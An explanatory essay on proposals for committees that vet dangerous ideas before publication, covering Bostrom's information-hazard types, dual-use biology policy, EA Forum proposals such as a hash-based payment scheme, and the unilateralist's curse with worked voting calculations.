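# Information hazard review committees: proposals for vetting dangerous ideas before publication

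## What an information hazard is, and who decides about publication now

An information hazard review committee judges whether, and in what form, a potentially dangerous idea or research result should be made public. Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have each worked with something close to one, and people who study catastrophic risks have proposed more general versions. The case for such a committee starts from the fact that some true information could help someone cause a catastrophe, and nobody can take it back once it has spread.

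The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and honest errors. A false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe does harm, but the remedy is to correct it, not to keep it secret. Bostrom catalogued the ways in which true information can hurt people but did not weigh them against its benefits, which he thought was necessary before drawing conclusions about policy. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) makes a similar point by reserving the word "risk" for a hazard whose likelihood and consequences have been taken into account. Calling a result an information hazard therefore does not settle whether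 to publish it.

Three of the hazards in Bostrom's catalogue are relevant to catastrophe, unlike much of the list, which includes spoilers and embarrassment. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently failed to neutralise. The researchers asked to publish without depositing the toxin's gene sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed, because the sequence might have made the toxin easier for a malicious reader to obtain.

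An *idea hazard* can cause harm even without technical details. Bostrom's example is the fission bomb. The idea alone that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be enough to guide a suitably prepared developer, and once one country has tested such a bomb, every other country knows that the effort can succeed. Cutting the technical details from a paper does little to reduce this kind of hazard.

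An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a danger that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and other people's alarm can help a would-be attacker find an effective one sooner. According to Lewis and colleagues, al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme in response to American worry about bioterrorism. They also attribute Japan's Second World War programme partly to the Geneva agreement in which Western powers renounced biological weapons, because the Japanese took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful.

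Attempts at suppression can have the same effect. Bostrom's harmless example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. It is hard to know how often this happens. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, compiled a digest of online writing about information hazards, in which one contributor points out that successful suppression leaves no trace, while commentators keep citing the same ten or so failures. A review committee would still have to consider this risk, because an attacker who learned of a refusal would know where to look.

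### How much harm, and how soon others would find it anyway

Few results deserve this kind of worry, so researchers need a quick way to identify them. *Information hazards* (Aird, 2020), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes checking two properties. "Potency" is how many people the information could affect, how strongly and for how long. "Counterfactual rarity" is how few other people already know it or will soon work it out.

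If potency is low, Aird advises sharing the information freely. If potency is high but the information is common, secrecy achieves little and the effort should go elsewhere. For example, everyone knows that nuclear weapons are possible, so it makes more sense to control nuclear materials than to hide that fact. Restricting the information itself is worth considering only when it is both potent and rare. Aird meant the test for individuals and expected organisations to need a modified version.

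Whether it is safe to share an easily discovered danger depends on who might exploit it. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, people can share it widely, since those attackers know it or soon will. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might never reach even an easy insight alone. Nonlinear's digest gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules. Anyone could have poisoned them for years, but the cases came all at once, after publicity. Researchers may be poor judges of whether an idea they find obvious would also be obvious to a criminal.

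Potency depends on what else is available. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A single piece matters less while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. That piece may be a practical skill or a broadly useful technique rather than an experimental result. Potency also changes with time, because a genome that nobody can build from is fairly safe to publish until synthesis becomes cheap. When the size of the danger is unclear, Lewis and colleagues recommend caution because they think underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

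Lewis and colleagues apply the test to two cases. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations published an experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, so the worst outcome was a smallpox virus that escapes the vaccine, which Lewis and colleagues rank as a threat to civilisation. The botulinum toxin seemed to them more like a possible weapon of terror, since even state programmes had struggled to spread lethal toxins widely. They conclude that the mousepox researchers needed stronger reasons to publish. However, another group at the same institution held that anyone could have predicted the mousepox result, which, if true, makes it less rare. The two questions show which facts each side would need to establish, but they do not settle such a case.

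### Between full publication and silence

Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating the hazard before doing the work, estimating how much the information would help well-meaning people and how much it would help malicious ones, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the malicious ones. The last recommendation implies that there are several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

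*Delay* is the simplest option. An author can publish a withheld result later but cannot withdraw a published one, so waiting keeps both choices open while someone studies the risk or builds a defence. But waiting harms people if the defence depends on the withheld result.

*Redaction* means publishing a work with its hazardous details removed. The botulinum researchers withheld the gene sequence, which left few other groups able to work on a countermeasure or check the claim. When other laboratories later received the bacterial strain, their tests contradicted the original findings on how far the sequence differed from known types and whether existing antitoxins worked. The redaction had helped an overestimate of the danger go uncorrected. Redaction can also hide too little, and Aird warns authors to check whether readers could reconstruct the missing part from what remains.

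Under *managed access*, vetted people receive the sensitive material on stated conditions, while everyone else receives only the non-sensitive material. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) outlines a strict version for sensitive research with AI. Trusted academic or government institutions would work through a monitored online service that checks identities, audits each interaction and revokes access instantly at any sign of dangerous intent. Deciding whom to admit is difficult. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of decisions about releasing AI systems whose parameters anyone could download, includes the possibility that a restriction mainly holds back a defender who failed to qualify for access.

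A discoverer can also *first warn those who can build a defence*. The norm in computer security is for researchers to keep quiet about a flaw until a fix exists. Aird gives the example of a biology student who notices a weakness in the health system that terrorists could exploit and reports it to the authorities without discussing it in public. The approach suits dangers that an identifiable party is responsible for and can fix quickly. A software company can often patch a program within weeks, but a new vaccine usually takes years, during which many people may have to keep the secret.

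An author can also take milder measures, such as leaving the possible misuse unmentioned or writing in dry technical language that attracts little notice. Lewis and colleagues list this obscurity as an option but doubt that it will keep working as the scientific literature becomes easier for outsiders to read.

### Who decides now

Biology has the most developed rules on these questions, and most of them are built around the term *dual-use research of concern*. "Dual-use" describes work that has peaceful uses but could also be used for harm, which is true of much of biology. The words "of concern" narrow the term. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity defines dual-use research of concern as life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misused to pose a significant threat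 to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security (quoted in Gronvall, 2017, *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*).

American regulators long used a list to apply the term. According to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness office, the policies of 2012 and 2014 covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, although research outside the list could also be of concern. The government dropped this approach in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. Those consequences include information hazards. But the policy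 mainly governs which experiments go ahead, and it doesn't change who makes most decisions about publication.

The decision to publish lies first with the *author*. Authors know the work best, but they have reasons to publish. Lewis and colleagues observe that funders increasingly require open data and that universities seldom grant tenure for papers a scientist has held back. Authors also know little about attackers. Gronvall doubts that anyone without extraordinary insight into hostile minds could foresee how a given finding might serve them, and WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) adds that many researchers may not recognise that their work could be misused. An author also cannot tell what others with the same result have decided. If any of them can publish alone, the most optimistic will decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

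The *employer* can check the author's judgement. Under the new American policy, institutions that propose or support federally funded life-science research with dangerous gain-of-function potential have until January 2027 to set up a review group of at least five experts with no conflict of interest in the work under review. Institutions without federal money are only encouraged to set one up. According to the University of South Alabama's *Dangerous Gain of Function (DGoF) Research* page, its biosafety office is still waiting for federal guidance. Even a diligent employer sees mainly its own laboratories, so it is unlikely to know how close a rival is to the same discovery, which it needs to know to judge the hazard. It also shares in the prestige of a striking paper.

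A *funder* can act earliest, before anyone has produced the dangerous result. The U.S. Government plans a single independent body to review risky proposals, normally within 90 days. But a proposal describes what scientists expect to find, and the Australian mousepox team, for example, had set out to control pests. If a funded project becomes dangerous, the researchers must halt it and notify the authorities within 24 hours, so the system again relies on the discoverer to recognise the danger. The prohibition also doesn't cover purely computational work, including designing novel biological agents in software, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern.

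*Editors* see the finished result, when secrecy is hardest to keep. Colleagues and conference audiences may already know it, as happened with one of the two H5N1 bird-flu papers of 2011. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel at this stage draws attention to the disputed finding. The American policy only suggests that editors consider stricter review for such manuscripts. No standard international method exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, and WHO describes journals' checks as voluntary and inconsistent. An editor who rejects a paper also cannot control where its author sends it next. Publishers and editors who met at WHO in September 2025 discussed the weakness that these alternative publication routes create, as well as their differing definitions of dual-use research, according to WHO's report of the meeting, *Governance of dual-use research*.

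The *state* has the strongest powers and uses them narrowly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American laws. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prohibit publication of patent applications that bear on national security. Elsewhere, openness is the default. A 1985 US directive left the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution. Governments may know more than scientists about hostile groups, but classification requires dividing information into secret and open, and Lewis and colleagues find no clear line between the two in biology. Much of what could help an attacker also helps doctors. Officials can also miss a hazard in an unclassified field until someone tells them about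 it.

A scientist with private money, or a theorist who needs no laboratory, may reach publication without anyone else having considered the hazard. Professional norms that permit withholding findings do not necessarily help, because they may not name who decides. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies this gap in its own rules and proposes a procedure to fill it. A review committee would involve people who did not make the discovery and have less to gain from its publication. They could still misjudge the hazard, but the discoverer would no longer decide alone.

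## The 2018 proposal for a committee, and the forum proposals that followed

In 2018 a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum led to a proposal for a committee that could serve the lone theorists whom existing rules mostly don't cover. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, and many of the forum's users study threats to human survival. The one-sentence proposal asks for a group of trusted people who would take responsibility for deciding whether an author should publish an idea and would read every submission promptly. Their contact details would be public, even if some of their names were not.

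The sentence is in a comment under a post by Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, who appears to have written the comment too. His post called for more open discussion of catastrophic risks, and much of the thread is an argument about that. The committee came up in reply to a simpler suggestion that authors should first consult a few people they trust.

### Whether general ideas are safe to discuss

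Turchin treated every public statement about a risk as a trade-off between two changes in probability:

V = ΔI − ΔIH

Here ΔI is how much the statement raises humanity's chance of survival by helping people prepare, and ΔIH is how much it raises the chance of catastrophe by informing malicious people. Turchin thought that open discussion of general ideas was usually worth the risk but that people should keep dangerous technical details secret. Defenders need a full list of dangers to plan, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. Secrecy also makes it hard to compare risks. Turchin believed that people overestimated the danger from asteroids, which were widely discussed in public, and underestimated biological dangers, which specialists were reluctant to discuss. He added that so much hazardous information might already be public that publishing more could hardly increase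 the danger. For example, anyone can download the genomes of pandemic influenza viruses.

Gregory Lewis, the first author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, replied that this default was too lax. He doubted that anyone can separate general ideas from technical ones so neatly. Most of the danger can come from the general idea, as with Bostrom's idea hazards. Even remarking that nobody is discussing the misuse of some technology may prompt people to investigate it.

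Lewis also rejected the argument from saturation. A commenter called eukaryote had cited Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on past biological weapons groups, which had great difficulty making usable weapons even when they already had a suitable pathogen. If that is right, attackers who find a genome online are still far from having a weapon, and further publication could help them a good deal.

Lewis argues for stricter defaults mainly because publication adds little. In biology, the people who can reduce a given risk are usually few and easy to identify: particular academics, parts of government and some civil society groups. Telling them privately achieves most of what publication would, with much less danger, so he would always try that first. His own rule of thumb was to avoid coming up with ideas that are both new and potentially dangerous, and not to publish them. By "new" he meant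 new to a fairly uninformed attacker, so the rule also covers drawing attention to something dangerous buried in the scientific literature. He would publish to get ahead of a more reckless person only if he knew that person was about to publish, which he expected to be rare.

Another participant objected that the effects of silence can be irreversible too. If someone had foreseen computer hacking when programmers were first adopting C, a warning might have persuaded its designers to make it safer and everyone else to avoid insecure languages. Instead, a mass of vulnerable code built up that is now very hard to replace. Lewis's private approach could have reached the designers, but persuading everyone else would have required a public argument. The participant accepted that this kind of lock-in might not matter much in biotechnology.

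### Widening the circle of confidants

Lewis's rule still leaves the author to judge what is dangerous. A participant therefore quoted advice that Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had given on a 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast. Asked what someone should do after discovering that human-level AI would probably arrive within ten years, Critch recommended treating the discovery like any other potentially dangerous idea. He said the discoverer should ask three trusted people who reason well about extinction to think about the consequences and whom to tell next, and should not write a blog post straight away.

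Critch compared the next stage to releasing new software, which engineers give to a few users first in case it crashes the whole network. The author and the first confidants spend a few days looking for dangers, then bring in a few more responsible people. They keep widening the group until the idea is clearly harmless, or until they understand the danger and have a plan for it.

He wanted people to start this process even when they felt fairly sure that an idea was safe. If 100 people each release an idea with an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even though each risk feels negligible to the person who has the idea.

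Turchin agreed with the advice and wrote that he already followed it, but that it had gone wrong for him. He said that simple ideas are rarely new and that few people can evaluate complicated ones. He thought Bostrom might be able to judge one after several days' work, but that the best thinkers have their own deadlines and no time for strangers' ideas. On one complex problem, Turchin knew three people who could follow his reasoning. One was dead, another did not answer his emails, and he thought the third was committed to his own mistaken view.

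That leaves the author's friends, who tend to like the author's work. Turchin once showed a text to friends, who told him it was good and posed no information hazard. People who did not know him had the opposite reaction.

He also worried that a reviewer might judge an idea false, and therefore harmless, for mistaken reasons. Nobody would then assess the danger, and the author would have what looks like permission to publish.

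Turchin's proposed committee would deal with the first two problems fairly directly. Its members would have agreed to read submissions, and most would not be the author's friends. The committee could still clear a dangerous idea by mistake, because it can misunderstand an idea as easily as one expert can. Members could guard against this by asking how much harm an idea would do if it worked, separately from whether they think it would work, though they would then spend time on some worthless ideas.

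### Who would use the committee

One commenter supported the idea because, although most people who actively study existential risk know somebody they can ask, there may be a long tail of people thinking in isolation, and one of them might eventually post something dangerous online. The commenter also noted that incentives strongly favour publishing, since someone outside the established groups gets little credit for keeping quiet.

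Isolated thinkers also have trouble finding suitable readers. One participant had struggled to get people to discuss his ideas, and he expected most new ideas to come from outsiders like him. Turchin replied that the best way to find someone who understands a specific problem is to publish on a forum like the one they were using, but that malicious people can read it there too. A committee with a public address would let an author ask for help without first publishing the idea.

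Turchin doubted that the forum's caution reached the people who mattered. He argued that leading researchers have enough authority to decide for themselves what counts as a hazard and that biologists do not read the forum, so the discussion affected only a small group in between. Someone had advised him not to repost a published scientific study because it might draw attention to the study's dangerous uses, but he thought the real problem was that scientists had done and published the work at all.

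Another participant answered that scientists need established procedures more than forum advice. A journal with a worrying manuscript could refer it to a special group of editors from several journals, who would not need to know the theory behind the arrangement. The participants also considered whether a group should wait for consensus or vote, and what majority a vote should require. These proposals do not cover people outside institutions, such as the growing number of amateur scientists one participant mentioned.

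The thread also shows why a trusted outside judge would be useful. Turchin had written that he could not prove that biological risks were more urgent than AI without presenting information that some might consider hazardous. A reader asked how anyone could check such a statement, since an author could use it to defend almost any claim. Turchin replied that he had discussed the material with some biologists and other researchers, whom he had chosen himself, and that they had concluded it was not hazardous. A committee could have told readers whether the claim had any basis without repeating the details.

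### Contacts, a hotline and a manual

Nobody appears to have set up the committee. Four years later, in *How to disclose a new x-risk?*, harsimony (2022) asked the same forum whether any group received reports of new existential risks and passed them to the right experts. Joseph Bloom answered that he knew of no organisation or documentation for this. He suggested approaching people who fund work on such risks, or the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has a reputation for taking information hazards seriously. Another user thought Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, came closest to a generally trusted group.

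harsimony doubted that anyone so prominent would reply to a stranger. Lewis answered that he, and he expected the others too, would much rather deal with a mistaken worry than see a real danger spread because someone had been too nervous to write. In January 2023 a member of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team offered a short contact form that people could fill in anonymously. He asked them to leave out sensitive details until he could arrange a secure conversation.

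This gave people a public contact, which was one of Turchin's three conditions. But the Open Philanthropy employee offered help without taking responsibility for decisions or promising to respond at any particular speed. Some people might not have used the form anyway. One user in the thread avoided discussing hazards with senior figures unless he knew them well enough to trust them. When the user "more better" asked for guidance in the March 2023 post *How to navigate potential infohazards*, one commenter recommended a route but admitted that it "doesn't scale very well", though they thought the field was not yet large enough for this to matter.

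By 2023 some people thought biosecurity had become too secretive. In August of that year, Nadia Montazeri asked in an EA Forum post how effective altruists could better handle information hazards in the field. She described newcomers who could not learn what was safe to discuss, because senior people disagreed and could not explain their judgements without revealing the information they wanted to protect. The newcomers deferred to the senior people and kept to a short list of approved projects, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light for disinfecting air.

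This caution also caused problems outside the movement. Montazeri calculated that powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, excluding storage, and noted that the devices last only about five years. To justify that spending, advocates would have to explain which unusual pathogens they feared and why ordinary equipment would fail, but they avoided discussing either. A professor who sympathised with the movement had told one of Montazeri's contacts that he could not see how its members expected to solve a problem they could not discuss.

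Montazeri suggested a hotline, a manual and a restricted online forum. The hotline would be a trusted person whom newcomers to biosecurity could text at any time to ask whether something was an information hazard, or where, if anywhere, they could discuss it. A hotline is simpler than a committee and probably faster, but it relies entirely on one person's judgement. If that person received many questions, they would also accumulate knowledge of many hazards.

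The manual would set out in advance what people should avoid, so that fewer of them needed to ask. A version already existed for biosecurity reading groups, with contact details for two advisers. It noted that one of them did not make grants in the field, which could matter to someone reluctant to confess a mistake to a potential funder. Montazeri thought this version was a good start but said it gave no guidance on blogs, tweets, shared documents or conversations with AI chatbots. One of its authors accepted that it left out many common situations. She also expected some colleagues to think it encouraged too much deference or secrecy. A manual also cannot illustrate its rules with realistic examples of new hazards.

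It is unclear how much such measures would reduce the silence. The head of the biosecurity programme at another grantmaker, Effective Giving, replied that information hazards were only one of several causes. Explaining decisions publicly took time, and his organisation also worried about its relationships with donors and its public image. He thought these other obstacles would be easier to overcome. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish had warned in 2019 that excessive strictness could also push discussion to unregulated forums, where well-meaning people spread dangerous ideas out of ignorance.

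### Paying authors to keep quiet

None of these arrangements rewards an author for staying silent. *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)* is an attempt to do so by two forum users, who spent four hours thinking about it and two discussing it. Their imagined organisation, also called Bad I.D.E.A., would pay people for dangerous ideas they had not published. It would work as follows:

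1. A researcher discovers an information hazard and writes a description of it, preferably a long one.
2. The researcher runs the description through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters.
3. The researcher sends only this string, the hash, to Bad I.D.E.A., which stores it.
4. If the hazard later becomes public, the researcher sends in the original description. Bad I.D.E.A. hashes it and checks that the result matches the stored string.
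5. Bad I.D.E.A. estimates how dangerous the idea is, pays the researcher, and deletes both the description and the hash.

A researcher who wants money sooner can reveal the description before anyone has published the hazard. Bad I.D.E.A. then deletes the description but keeps the hash.

The scheme works because a hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. *Hashmarks* (2023), a proposal for testing AI systems on dangerous knowledge without revealing the correct answers, gives the example of a website that stores a hash of each user's password. When someone logs in, the website hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash, so it can check the password without storing it.

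A matching hash therefore shows that the researcher had exactly this text when they made the deposit, which is good evidence that they did not copy the idea from a later publication. It does not show that the idea was true or dangerous, that the researcher thought of it first, or that they told nobody else. The description should be long, because anyone who had the hash of a short, predictable phrase could guess phrases until one matched.

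The hash also prevents Bad I.D.E.A. from acting as a review committee when the researcher makes the deposit. Nobody else has read the idea, so nobody can tell the researcher that it is harmless and worth publishing, or that the relevant authorities need to know about it. The researcher still decides alone whether to publish, but now has a financial reason not to.

The payment depends on four quantities: the danger of the idea (d), the time between its discovery and the claim (t), the number of people who found it (n), and the probability that someone else would have discovered it anyway (p). One of the authors, niplav, in *niplav's shortform*, gives this formula:

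payment = d·t/n + p·√d

An alternative is meant to punish people who go looking for hazards:

payment = d·t/n − (1 − p)·√d

Both authors saw that the scheme might encourage people to research and create information hazards. They hoped to prevent this by paying more for ideas that others would probably have found anyway, because a person who stumbles on an obvious danger has not searched for one. An example with arbitrary units shows how far the formulas do this. Suppose two ideas each have a danger of 100 and each researcher waits two years. Five people have found the first idea, and p is 0.9. One person, who searched for it deliberately, has found the second, and p is 0.1.

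The first formula pays 49 to each discoverer of the obvious idea and 201 to the person who went looking for the obscure one. The alternative pays 39 and 191. It always pays √d less than the first formula, whether the idea was easy or hard to find, so it doesn't shift the reward away from deliberate searching. In this example, the searcher would lose money only if they claimed within about a month.

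Dividing by n causes this problem because obvious ideas have more discoverers. One option considered was to let the total payment grow as more people found an idea independently. If it grew in proportion, the obvious idea would earn 209 under the first formula and the obscure one 201, which is at least the right order. But the division was meant to discourage people from sharing ideas. Without it, a researcher could tell a friend, who could deposit a separate description and collect a payment too. The hashes would not expose them, because two descriptions of the same idea in different words have unrelated hashes.

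Payment on publication creates another bad incentive. A researcher who has deposited a hash is paid when the hazard becomes public, and could post it anonymously to make that happen. Offering early payment reduces the temptation, but the organisation's staff must then read hazards that are still secret. The authors worried that staff would remember what they read, and that malicious people would treat the organisation as a repository of dangerous ideas and a place to recruit. They listed solutions that they acknowledged were unrealistic, including drugs that erase memories and AI systems trained to judge how dangerous an idea is.

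niplav and the co-author concluded that in biosecurity the disadvantages probably outweighed the advantages, so they called the scheme "Bad". They reached the opposite conclusion for research that makes AI systems more capable. Their only stated reason was that AI researchers have poor norms about sharing and tend to put hazardous results straight onto a public preprint server. The difference makes some sense, because where people publish almost everything, even a badly designed payment might keep some dangerous results private, whereas many biosecurity specialists already keep quiet without being paid. But in either field the payment would attract people who look for hazards, and they did not estimate how many. They described their equations as pointers and strongly discouraged anyone from acting on the proposal alone.

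## Why a group should decide: the unilateralist's curse

Most of the forum's proposals would stop an author from deciding alone. The main theoretical argument for this is in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The paper shows that when any member of a group can release something, the group will release harmful things too often, even if every member is unbiased and cares only about the common good.

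"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" includes a hypothetical example in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences, or it could help someone make a weapon. Nearly all the scientists want to keep the result secret because of the danger, but one of them believes that publishing would do more good than harm. He tells people at a conference what the group has found, and the details soon spread. He may have reasoned as carefully as his colleagues, but his estimate decided the outcome because it was the most favourable to publication.

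### The model

The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Several people can each release the information, and one release is enough.
2. Each person wants to release it only if this would do more good than harm overall, and the effect is the same whoever does it.
3. Each person's estimate of the effect contains a random error. The errors are independent of one another and are as likely to be too high as too low.
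4. Each person acts on their own estimate.

Let V be the true net value of release. Each person's estimate is V plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so V is measured in units of the typical error. If V = −1, release is harmful, and a person wrongly thinks it beneficial whenever their error is greater than +1. The probability of this, p, is 15.9%. If N people can release the information, the chance of a wrongful release is:

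P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This gives 29.2% for two people, 49.9% for four, 57.8% for five and 96.8% for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues say the figure for four people passes 50%, which is slightly too high. P approaches 100% as N grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be.

The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so as the group grows. In auctions, economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

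Letting anyone publish releases almost every idea worth releasing, along with many that are not. If V = +1, four people will withhold the idea only if all four underestimate it badly, which happens about 0.06% of the time.

The size of the problem depends on how difficult the judgement is. If V = −3, the harm is three times the typical error and one person makes the mistake 0.13% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is below 1% in a group of five, but 12.6% in a group of 100. In a large scientific field, one person can therefore release something that nearly everyone else would recognise as a bad idea.

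Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the unilateralist's curse was at work when one research team built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, notes that specialists already knew this was possible, because others had assembled far larger genomes. But news coverage of the work spread the idea to people who would probably not have made the connection. Scientists still disagree about whether the benefits justified the risk, so this is at most a possible case of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues give a clearer example from outside science. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the 1850s, and almost none did. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

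### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to achieve this.

The simplest remedy is *deliberation*. If everyone shares their evidence and reasoning, their estimates may converge. But people who have made the same discovery may not know about one another, and well-informed people often still disagree after a full discussion.

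People who cannot talk to one another can adjust their own estimates. Just as a sensible bidder asks what an item is probably worth if everyone else has valued it less, a discoverer can ask how good publication would be if everyone else who could publish had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for publishing when V is equally likely to be positive or negative and usually no larger than the typical error. Two people should each publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. When V = −1, raising the threshold for four people from 0 to 1 reduces the risk of wrongful publication from 49.9% to 8.8%. But when V = +1, all four then stay silent 6.3% of the time.

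*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, argues that fully rational people would make some such adjustment anyway. Its model replaces the estimates with a simpler signal that tells each person whether publication is good or bad. Suppose three people each have a signal that is right 75% of the time, and good and bad ideas are equally common. If everyone follows their signal, one person's choice to publish matters only when the other two stay silent, which means their signals both said publication was bad. With two bad signals and one good one, the chance that publication is good is only 25%, so the person with the good signal should stay silent.

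But if everyone reasons this way, no one can learn anything about the others' signals from their silence, so each person again has reason to follow their own. The solution is for someone with a good signal to publish at random with a certain probability, which is about 15% in a group of 15.

This means that even a large group is not certain to make the mistake, but randomising is still a poor way to decide. With the same numbers, the post's formulas give a 98.7% chance that 15 people who simply follow their signals will publish a harmful idea. Rational people who randomise would still publish it about 43% of the time and suppress a good idea about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in either direction only 1.7% of the time. The post recommends collaboration for this reason. Randomising also requires each person to know how many others have the idea and how reliable their judgement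 is, but a discoverer seldom knows either.

The remaining remedy is to *defer to a group or institution*. People can keep their own opinions as long as they do not act on them alone. Even an arbitrary rule would help. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting the tallest person decide removes most of the expected loss, because only that person's mistake can then cause harm. More practical rules are to obey existing laws and customs that prevent unilateral action, or to hold a majority vote and accept the result. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and publish only if they think it would pass.

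People can also create a new procedure when no suitable one exists. In 1974 many American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

A review committee is an institution of this kind, but it removes the curse only if everyone who has the idea defers to it. If two of five discoverers ignore the committee and follow their own estimates, there is a 29.2% chance that at least one wrongly publishes, however good the committee's judgement is. National laws have the same weakness, since the most permissive country may allow what all the others forbid.

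### How many votes a committee should require

Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote among five people does nearly as well as knowing V exactly. They do not work out when a committee should require more than a majority. The following figures are an original calculation from their model, for a committee of five members who each vote for release if their own estimate of V is positive. V is equally likely to be −1 or +1.

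| Votes needed for release | Harmful ideas released | Beneficial ideas blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Three of five (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| Five of five (unanimity) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A 3–2 vote for release is fairly weak evidence that release is beneficial. Each member is right 84.1% of the time, so each vote changes the odds by a factor of 5.3 (84.1/15.9). Opposing votes cancel out, so a 3–2 result leaves one vote, and the odds that release is beneficial are 5.3 to 1. A 4–1 result leaves three votes, and the odds are 5.3³, or about 149 to 1.

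The best rule depends on these odds and on how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful block. A majority is best until a wrongful release is about 5 times as bad as a wrongful block. Above that, the committee should require four votes, and above about 149 times it should require unanimity. Above about 4,200 times, even five votes in favour are not strong enough evidence to justify release. Letting any one member release an idea makes sense only if a wrongful block is more than 149 times as bad as a wrongful release.

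These limits depend on what share of the submitted ideas is beneficial. If nine in ten were, a vote for release would more often be right, and majority rule would remain best until a wrongful release did about 48 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, reached a similar conclusion about solar geoengineering, where one country could cheaply cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere without other countries' agreement. He assumed that acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act cause unequal harm, and showed that a supermajority vote produces the best collective outcome in his model.

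A yes-or-no vote also discards information, because a member who is almost certain counts the same as one who can hardly decide. If the five members averaged their estimates instead, they would be wrong only 1.3% of the time in each direction. Few people can put a number on the value of publishing an idea, but members could at least say how confident they are.

The figures for unanimity are the least reliable, because they assume that members vote on their own estimates. Under unanimity, one member's yes vote matters only if everyone else votes yes. A member who realises this may set aside their own doubts, and the committee would then release more harmful ideas than the table suggests. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power*, studied a rule under which a majority decides unless any member uses a veto, so a member can vote no without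 blocking the proposal. They show that this rule leaves nobody worse off than the usual unanimity rules do, and some better off.

### When the assumptions fail

The benefit of a vote depends on members making independent mistakes. If the errors of all five are independent, a majority wrongly releases the idea 3.1% of the time. If half the variance in each member's error is common to all of them, the rate rises to about 10.6%. If all five make the same error, it is 15.9%, the same as for one member alone.

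*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, is more optimistic. It cites Krishna Ladha's finding that majority voting can still work when votes are somewhat correlated. But the members of a committee on dangerous ideas might have trained in the same field, read the same few papers and worried about the same scenarios, and voting cannot correct a bias they all share. A commenter on another LessWrong post points out that when most people take their opinion from one teacher, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

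Shared errors among the discoverers would also weaken the case for a committee. If they all misread the same evidence in the same way, five people are no more likely to publish than one. The curse is worst when they disagree for independent reasons.

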